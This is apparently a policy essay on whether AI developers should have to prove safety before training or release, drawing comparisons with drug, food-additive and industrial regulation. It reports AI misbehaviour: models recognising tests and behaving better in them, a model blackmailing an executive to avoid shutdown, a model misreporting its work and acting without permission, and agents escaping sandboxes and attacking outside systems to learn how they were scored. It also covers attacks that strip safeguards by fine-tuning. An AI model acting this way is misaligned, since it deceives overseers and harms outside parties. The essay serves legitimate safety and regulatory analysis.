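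HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical hazards and reduced the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must take any measure that looks reasonable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that operators near the upper limit of risk should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit, but said that nobody had settled how the ratio should change with the risk.

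The clinics' expected risk is half a death a year among 100,000 patients, or 5 in a million, so the ALARP test applies. Suppose nurses could skim the routine messages on the day they arrive, which would catch half of the system's misses and cost £150,000 a year. This would save a quarter of a life a year on average, worth about £410,000 at the 2008 value. The clinics would have to do it, and their safety case would fail the ALARP test until they did, even though the same evidence is clear and convincing proof that the risk is within the limit. If the checks cost £10 million a year, the clinics could refuse, since that is about 24 times the benefit.

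HSE's limits for individuals don't transfer well to a product with a billion users. A yearly risk of death of one in a million counts as broadly acceptable, but among OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users it would mean 1,200 deaths a year. HSE recognises that the total can be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low. It proposes a limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people. The COMAH guidance extends this by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. HSE never intended the rule for AI, but for an event that killed all 8.2 billion people alive, it would give a limit of about one in 820 billion per year, which no safety case could support.

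### From affirmative safety to OpenAI's guidelines

Wasil and colleagues applied this way of regulating risk to advanced AI in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator would set an acceptable probability for each kind of disaster, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. Their examples are 1 in 100,000 for a biological weapon made with AI or a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these figures only as illustrations and don't specify a time period. If each figure applied to one developer for one year, ten developers at the limit would together have about a 1% chance of losing control of AI over a century.

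Their paper is more useful on the kinds of evidence a developer might present, which include a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One proposed test uses up to 100 models that all behave identically in a chosen set of situations. Trainers have taught some to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention, and the developer has to find those models by examining how they work internally. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

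Two years later, Lee and colleagues explained why the traditional method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they may never have a complete list of dangers. They may also lack correct answers to check the model against, in which case they have to argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues offered reusable templates for such arguments and tried them on a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. The templates should help reviewers notice missing claims and compare cases from different developers. But a developer could complete a template for the clinics and still overlook a danger like the one to the man with indigestion.

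OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further than most companies had by saying that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) points out that the guidelines cover this stage of training and not the use of the finished model.

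OpenAI has since extended the idea. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then proposed that every company should show it has adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how to enforce this and what governments would do. A leading developer has thus accepted much of the burden of proof in principle, but without an outside authority it would still judge for itself whether it had met that burden.

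### What tests of a model can support

The simplest safety case for a general-purpose system is that the model cannot do serious harm. If a model cannot plan a cyberattack even with expert help, it hardly matters whether it would try. This argument is fairly convincing for weak models, provided the testers gave the model good tools and tried hard to make it succeed. It fails once the model can do such harm, which is also when an authority has most reason to worry. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model's abilities, or that the model itself will not misuse them.

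Developers test safeguards by asking experts to attack them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much longer than others. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological information from one model, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Such results can support a claim that an attack takes a certain amount of skilled work. That may be enough to stop a casual criminal, but it gives little reason to believe that a determined group would fail. Simple tests can also miss attacks that develop over a long conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) describes research in which Anthropic criticised tests that use a single prompt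 and count refusals, because a user can change the context gradually.

All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether language models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one conversation of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, but some models say without being asked that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests.

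Models may also act on such suspicions. In an Anthropic experiment from June 2025, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Still, the gap is large enough to undermine a safety case that relies on good behaviour in tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had seen so much of this suspicion in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) without substantial further experiments.

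The possible error is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

(1 − a) × the rate in real use.

If a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises, the tests understate its failure rate by a factor of ten. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model recognises the same share of them. Under the OpenAI guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set a level above which a model may not proceed. This is sensible, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it, so a low measured recognition rate is only weak reassurance.

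Tests can still find serious faults. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

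This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect some kinds of misbehaviour, and that the company will sometimes give up a release because of the results. But finding faults in one model does not show that the next model to pass has none. Suppose half of all new models have a serious fault, and the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones and never reject a sound one. One in six of the models that pass will then be faulty. The Astra decision doesn't reveal the real percentages, because nobody knows which faults the tests missed.

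Researchers can estimate how many faults a test misses by planting some. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its internals or training data. This suggests that outside examiners need more access than an ordinary customer has. However, one planted goal is too few to give a detection rate, and a fault nobody planned might be harder to find.

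### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

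In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Military safety cases had become long and obscure, and contractors often wrote them with little help from the people who operated the equipment. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". The new name would matter if it changed what the writers looked for. Someone asked to show that a system is safe has a reason to stop once they have collected favourable evidence, and an AI company with a release date has a stronger reason. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of employees who spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little of it making the system safer.

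The engineer Nancy Leveson has used the Nimrod in a broader criticism of safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gives this one failure far more space than the work of researchers who report benefits. But he agrees that rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work is lacking, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. The Nimrod's safety case failed badly, but we can't tell from that failure whether the aircraft would have been safer without one.

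Independent review, the usual answer from supporters of safety cases, is not enough by itself to catch such failures, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need access to the evidence and freedom to publish what they find. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company testing claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of Altman's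 earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. They still allow a considerably better review than one that relies on documents the company has chosen.

Another safeguard is to have someone argue against the safety case in writing. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026) describes OpenAI's guidelines, under which a colleague looks for flaws in each safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. In the clinics' example, this colleague might have asked about patients who died at home. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run.

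The procedure works only if employees feel free to object. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. An authority reading an internal objection could not tell what its writer had chosen to omit.

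Developers could also state how confident they are in each claim, which makes it harder to hide a weak step in a long document. The 87% figure for the clinics was calculated as if the claims about the number of urgent messages and the chance that a miss leads to death were certain. If the reviewers are only 90% confident of each of those two claims, and doubts about the three claims are independent, their confidence that all three are true is 0.87 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 70%. That is below the 75% that judges associated with clear and convincing evidence. A case with ten claims would need more than 97% confidence in each to reach the same standard.

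## What is being approved, and at what moment

A safety case applies to one system in one setting, so a change to either can undermine it. This is a problem for premise 3, which requires the approved system to be the one that later acts. Medicines meet this requirement fairly easily, but AI developers often change their models and the products around them. Premise 3 also assumes that serious harm does not occur before approval, but in 2026 several models did harm while their developers were still testing or training them.

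### The model, the system, the product or the use

An authority could approve the trained model, which is essentially a large file of weights. It could approve the model together with the instructions, filters and tools that the developer puts around it. It could also approve a finished product, such as an app that drafts X-ray reports, or only one particular use of that product, such as drafting reports on adult chest X-rays for a radiologist to check.

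Evidence is easiest to collect for a single use, because testers know what inputs to expect and what the right answers are. But approving individual uses wouldn't cover cyberattacks, since attackers won't apply for approval. The hacking ability that worried Hassett belongs to Mythos itself, so an authority that examined only products would have to assess it again for every product built on Mythos. Most companies making those products would know far less about the model than Anthropic does.

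An authority can't tell from the model alone whether a group of clinics can safely let it sort patients' messages, because that also depends on which patients write in and how quickly the nurses respond. The authority would probably have to examine the model for the gravest dangers and each product for the risks of its particular use.

### One model, four changes

Suppose an authority has approved a chatbot because of three findings. None of 3 million test replies was a serious failure, which rules out a failure rate above one in a million. Outside experts needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards. Even with the best tools the testers had, the model could not complete a cyberattack on a practice network.

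Two months later, the developer retrains the model slightly to improve its arithmetic. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where its reply has changed. If p is the old failure rate and δ is the share of replies that have changed, the new rate is at most

p + δ.

With p at one in a million and δ at 1%, this is about one in 100, or 10,000 times the rate the authority accepted. The developer could get a lower figure by running both versions on 3 million prompts and grading only the 30,000 or so replies that differ. If none of these is a serious failure, the changes add at most about one in a million to the failure rate. This would save a lot of work for a system that only marks messages urgent or routine. A chatbot, however, is likely to word almost every reply differently after an update, so the developer would have to grade nearly all of them.

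Next, a bank fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. The authority has never examined the resulting version, and the 40-hour finding may no longer hold for it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. Newer models may resist this better, and fine-tuning does not affect a separate filter that checks the model's replies.

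The bank then lets the model make payments. Its weights stay the same, so an authority that had approved only the weights would have nothing to review. But a clerk may notice a wrong account number in a chat window, whereas an agent may send the money. An agent also takes many steps for each task. If one step in 1,000 contains an error that a person would have caught, an agent that takes 50 unchecked steps per task will make at least one such error in about 5% of its tasks. The original tests counted serious failures in conversation and would not have counted many of these errors.

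Better tools can also make a model more capable. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after training, including giving it tools, and estimated that most of them raised benchmark scores by more than increasing training computation fivefold would have. The failed cyberattack therefore shows only what the model could do with the tools available at the time.

Finally, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can now run a copy without the filters and fine-tune away the remaining safeguards, so the 40-hour finding is almost irrelevant. The cyberattack test is still informative if the testers tried to improve the model as a skilled outsider would. But the authority can no longer correct a mistake, because nobody can recall every copy.

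Kaplan's formula calls for stronger evidence when a model's weights will be published. If the authority could withdraw a dangerous model after three months, a false approval might do about as much harm as a false refusal, and the authority would need to be just over 50% confident that the model was safe. If the weights were published and the model went on doing harm at the same rate for five years, the harm would be 20 times as great, and the threshold would rise to about 95%.

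Requiring a new approval after every change would keep the evidence up to date. But if each review took six months, as the faster drug reviews do, and the developer updated the model every two months, the approved version would be about three versions behind by the time it went on sale.

### What made approval work for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the fullest comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?*. They argue that approval regulation is powerful because it combines compulsory testing with a veto. The regulator can insist on good experiments because a company needs the results to sell its product. Companies also want to keep the regulator's trust, since newer drugs tend to earn more than older ones and each needs approval.

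According to Carpenter and Ezell, this worked for drugs under rather favourable conditions. The regulator knows which molecule it is examining and which company is responsible for it. It has a good idea of what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and statistical methods for measuring how often it does. It knows about trials because a company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in the US. Selling a new drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. Doctors and courts also help control how people use a drug after approval.

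Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Fine-tuning and new tools make it harder to decide when a model counts as new and to combine evidence across versions. If a model has 1,000 fine-tuned versions and each completes 3,000 uses without a failure, an authority that could treat them as one product would have 3 million uses as evidence and could rule out a failure rate above one in a million. If the versions differ too much to be pooled, it could rule out only a rate above one in 1,000 for each.

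Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can attach reliable probabilities to the gravest risks, or even list them all. They compare expert attacks on AI models with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined. Drug regulators face surprises too, but they have decades of experience with how drugs harm the body.

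Their third concern is that risks from AI can spread. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, but someone can use a dangerous model against people in countries that never approved it. Strict rules in one country might also drive laboratories to a more lenient one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines. Enforcement at home would also be difficult. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce existed to examine AI developers.

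Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could help reveal unreported projects, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Governments could start with registration and incident reporting, and add a veto once testing improves, much as American drug law did over several decades. The FDA also learned to approve many drugs on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. An AI authority would need similar early signs of catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of established ones as perhaps the greatest obstacle.

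This gradual approach is sensible for harms a country can recover from. As they acknowledge, it is much less attractive if the first serious mistake might be a catastrophe.

### Examining software somewhat like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to judge generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in medical devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page describes the paper as a request for comments, not a statement of policy. No device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a way the agency regulates, according to MedTech Dive, so the paper's ideas remain untested.

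The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, it writes that the possible range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). These doubts deserve some weight because supporters of proof before release often cite the FDA as a model. The agency has not given up on evidence before sale. It is considering an assessment of each device's competence, loosely based on how medical authorities assess doctors, who qualify without facing every case they might meet.

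The authority would examine the finished device as people will use it, not the general-purpose model inside it. It would place each function of the device on two axes of risk. The first is how independently the software acts, for which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps: informing someone, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

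The clinics' message sorter directs nurses' actions, and a missed heart attack could be fatal, so the sorter would probably rank fairly high on both axes. The FDA also asks how to weigh false alarms. A sorter that marked every message urgent would never miss an emergency, but the nurses might be too busy to answer the real emergencies in time.

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes evidence that would come in two stages. The first, benchmarking, would assess the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and handling of unfamiliar cases, without using it on patients. The second, clinical confirmation, would check that the device works in real or realistic conditions. Old patient records might be enough for a low-risk device. The maker of a riskier one might run it alongside staff without letting it affect care, or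 conduct a randomised trial.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can infer a lot from a few questions because they have long experience of how people who pass such exams later perform. A language model can answer a hard question about heart disease and then fail on an easy one, for reasons that nobody would expect in a person. A blind spot also matters more in a device, which might assess 30 million patients a year, than in a doctor, who might see 3,000. But testers can put a device through far more cases than any medical student could answer, and can repeat the exam whenever they like.

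The FDA has not decided how good an AI device must be. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. If the median nurse misses 2% of urgent messages and a panel misses 0.5%, a device that sorts messages and misses 1% of the urgent ones would meet the median standard but not the panel standard. The median seems fairer if the device replaces ordinary care, but the panel may be a better standard if patients could otherwise get a second opinion.

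The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI developers among others, supports the two axes in principle but objects that reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It also objects that abrupt boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks rather than general "competency".

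The last objection is persuasive, because good performance on one task may reveal little about performance on another. But testing task by task works only if the maker can list the tasks, which is difficult for a device that accepts any question from a patient.

Lawyers have found other gaps. Lenz points out that the FDA does not explain how a maker should derive its pass marks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency has not said how much evidence each combination of risks would require. They also disagree about whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while Lenz thinks the steps before sale fit existing procedures and only the later monitoring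 might need new powers.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA might handle later changes with a tool it already uses, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The message sorter's plan might allow any update that still finds all 200 urgent messages in the original test and 200 newer ones. The maker could then improve the sorter without waiting months each time.

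Such a plan is harder to follow if the maker has built its device on another company's model. The model's developer might change it without asking, which could suddenly make the sorter worse. Covington notes that the FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such changes. The simplest control is to keep using a fixed version, if the developer agrees to keep it available.

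The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite. Mondaq explains that filing it would not amount to approval of the model. This approach is reasonable for medicine, where the danger comes mostly from how a model is used, but it would do nothing about a model that helps people hack.

The paper's most significant idea may be that the FDA could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted by Axios) in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Part of the proof would then come after release. Lenz observes that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

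The monitoring may also not happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. An authority that approves a device on weaker evidence therefore needs a way to suspend the approval automatically if the later evidence does not arrive.

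### Harm before release

All of these methods apply to products that are on sale or about to be. Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened before the systems involved reached that stage.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

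On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including one internal model, had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the company had configured the tests wrongly and that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during the year. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

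The main harm in the Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches was unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. This was far from a catastrophe, but the victims had not agreed to be part of a test and could not have protected themselves by refusing to buy the product.

A rule that applied only at release would have stopped none of these incidents directly, because developers could test and train a model without permission to sell it. It might have helped indirectly, since a company expecting to apply for approval soon would have had a reason to check its test environment more carefully, much as drug companies try to keep the FDA's trust. But the rule would also have required more testing of the kind that led to several of these incidents, because a developer can hardly show that a model is unable to hack without letting it try.

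Refusing to approve an AI model does not remove the danger it poses. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, where few people would want to steal it. A refused AI model would still be on the developer's computers, where employees might use it and thieves might copy it. A company that built a powerful model only for its own use would never have to apply for approval.

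### Approval before training or internal use

The comparison with medicines supports earlier control. A drug company needs permission to test a new drug on people as well as to sell it. The closest equivalent for AI would be permission to run a model in any way that might affect outsiders, including in a test from which the model could escape.

Before training, however, the authority has no model to examine. *Certified Safe* would still require authorisation at this point, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it for large training runs, later modifications and even the operation of data centres. The developer could predict some of the new model's abilities from smaller models, but probably not well enough to prove it harmless. The developer's evidence would have to be mostly about its precautions, such as how it isolates the model, who monitors it and who can shut it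 down.

Approval before internal use could rely on some tests of the model itself. A developer might first run it without tools on isolated computers, then with tools on a simulated network, and then with a few employees, asking permission at each stage. Drug trials also begin cautiously. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the model. A training run can produce thousands of slightly different versions, and no authority could approve each one before the next appeared.

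Licensing the laboratory would make more sense. Governments already do something similar for places that handle dangerous viruses, where inspectors check the seals and procedures without examining every sample. The developer would also have an easier claim to prove, because formal verification could cover much of a precise requirement such as "no data leaves this network except through one monitored channel".

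Inspectors could also test how well a developer detects escapes by staging harmless ones without warning and counting how many it notices within an hour. If the developer noticed all of about 60, inspectors could rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above 5% for escapes of that kind. OpenAI would probably have done badly in such a test in July, given how long it took to recognise its own agents' work. A good result would be only moderately reassuring, because agents might escape in ways that no inspector had thought to imitate.

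A licence granted once would not be enough. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and strengthened its controls, yet an agent got past its restrictions in September. An authority that wanted to prevent such incidents would need inspectors who could return without notice and stop a training run. It would also need staff who could understand experiments that companies keep secret from one another, and it would have to protect the information those staff gathered against theft.

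## What happened where other products had to be proven safe first

Makers of food additives, recreational drugs, medicines and airliners have all had to satisfy an authority before selling a product, under rules that allowed very different amounts of harm. Their histories offer some evidence on premise 4, the claim that enough useful products will pass soon enough for innovation to continue.

### The Delaney Clause

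In 1958 the US Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before they used it. A House committee explained that "safe" meant "a reasonable certainty" of no harm and could not mean "proof beyond any possible doubt", according to *Pesticide Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

Congress made an exception for cancer. Under a proviso that Representative James Delaney proposed, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress added a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960. The Delaney Clause applies once the FDA finds that an additive has caused cancer in a suitable test. It does not require the manufacturer to prove that the additive could never cause cancer.

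*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) explains how the clause became stricter over time although its wording stayed the same. Until the mid-1950s, chemists usually reported anything below 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide as zero. Their methods then improved greatly. The older methods would probably have missed 39 of 60 chemicals that FDA researchers found in food in the early 1980s. Toxicologists were also testing more substances and finding more that caused tumours. As a result, more of the substances in food could fall under the ban, though the food may have been no more dangerous than before.

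The FDA rarely used the clause. Merrill, the agency's chief counsel in the 1970s, counted only four times when it had relied on the clause to refuse a substance. Congress had exempted pesticides on raw crops and uses the government had approved before 1958. The agency also had some freedom to decide what counted as an additive and which tests were good enough.

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals. Government scientists put a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The campaign group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial, and observed that eating one peanut every 250 days could be riskier because of a natural toxin that the FDA permits in small amounts. But the court concluded "with some reluctance"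 that Congress had left no exception for small risks.

If all 242 million Americans had used Orange No. 17, there would have been about a 1-in-80 chance of even one extra cancer among them over their lifetimes. Red No. 19 could have caused about 27 extra cancers. The risk to each user was still tiny, but a government trying to limit total harm might reasonably have treated the two dyes differently, which the clause did not allow.

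The D.C. Circuit also noticed that the clause could make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law allowed. Nobody seems to have pointed this out to Congress. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that scientists knew no way to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. Several members of Congress also thought colourings only improved appearance, so little seemed to be lost by an absolute ban.

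The Delaney Clause caused problems for pesticides. Processing food sometimes concentrated their residues, which brought them under the clause even if the pesticide was legal on the raw crop. In 1992 another appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore tiny risks either. Congress responded in 1996 by moving pesticide residues out of the clause and requiring a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which it expected the agency to interpret as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The Congressional Research Service points out that the clause still covers other additives, although many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it.

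The FDA has continued to enforce the rule with apparent reluctance. *Food Additive Reform*, an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes how the agency withdrew approval in 2018 from synthetic flavourings that it considered safe. In January 2025 it did the same with Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that large doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats, through hormonal changes to which people are much less sensitive. Researchers had not seen the tumours in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. Even the highest likely human intake was less than a hundredth of a dose that had no such hormonal effect in the rats. The agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that it had to revoke the approval anyway.

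The FDA had already made its finding about the rats in 1990, when it ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics, but the dye stayed in food for another 35 years. Even though the rule left the agency no discretion, the agency applied it to food only after a group of petitioners insisted.

An AI rule based on the Delaney Clause might refuse any model that ever gave a tester forbidden biological information. Such a rule would have excluded every system whose safeguards the UK AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025. It would also become stricter whenever testers improved, as the clause did, which would give developers a reason to prefer bad testers. The comparison is weaker for the effects of a ban, because a maker of sweets can use a different dye, whereas a hospital or a programmer may have no safer substitute for a useful AI system. It is also weaker for harm, because a dye injures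 people one at a time. Regulators can count the cancers and change the rule, but after an irreversible catastrophe it would be too late to do so.

### New Zealand's low-risk drugs

New Zealand chose a less demanding limit. New synthetic drugs were reaching shops as "legal highs" faster than officials could ban them. According to a 2012 government paper published on Scoop, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had proposed making sellers show first that their products posed no undue risk. Under the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*, the regulatory authority should approve a product that poses "no more than a low risk of harm" to its users. Every other product stays illegal until the authority has assessed it.

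The Act sets no numerical threshold for "low risk". Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *‘Legal highs’ and animal testing* suggested that a low-risk drug should be unlikely to kill at a low single dose, should not cause harm that builds up with repeated use, should not damage genes or unborn children, and should have little potential for addiction. Alcohol would fail at least the last two tests, but the Act exempts alcohol and tobacco.

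For ten months, the authority let some existing products stay on sale under interim approvals. About 40 products had one, according to TalkingDrugs' *New Zealand’s Regulation of New Psychoactive Substances Doomed to Fail*. On 8 May 2014, Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals and suspended new applications. It also prohibited the expert committee from considering animal tests, except foreign tests showing that a product was too dangerous. The health minister, Tony Ryall, argued that animal testing was necessary for medicines but not justifiable for recreational drugs, according to Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed* (2014).

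The authority has approved nothing since then, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's register, which also shows no applications. Stewart Jessamine, a ministry official, said in the NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* that he and the expert committee did not think a product could win approval without animal tests. Researchers normally use such tests to check whether a new drug causes cancer or birth defects before giving it to people, so a company that could not rely on animal tests would have trouble showing that its product was low-risk.

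The animal-testing rule was probably the largest obstacle. Companies may also have been deterred because clinical trials are expensive and Parliament had just removed every product from the market in one day. Nobody applied, so we don't know whether the authority would have found another way to assess a drug.

The Act doesn't seem to have reduced harm much either. The ministry's own review concluded that the Act had not achieved its purpose, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high Act failing to meet objectives*. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, although the 2013 figure covers less than six months, when many products were still legal. In 2018 coroners provisionally linked synthetic cannabis to at least 40 deaths over about a year. Some of those people might have used illegal drugs even if shops had sold approved ones, so the deaths are only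 weak evidence against the Act.

An AI authority could create the same problem without meaning to. Since models may recognise tests and behave better in them, an authority might count a failed test against a model but give a passed test no weight. It would have a good scientific reason, whereas New Zealand's was ethical, but the effect would be similar unless the developer could offer other evidence, such as proof that the model was isolated from dangerous tools. New Zealand could tolerate an empty market more easily than most governments could with AI, because few voters were demanding new recreational drugs and few employers depended on them.

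### American medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA could refuse an application, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the drug could usually go on sale.

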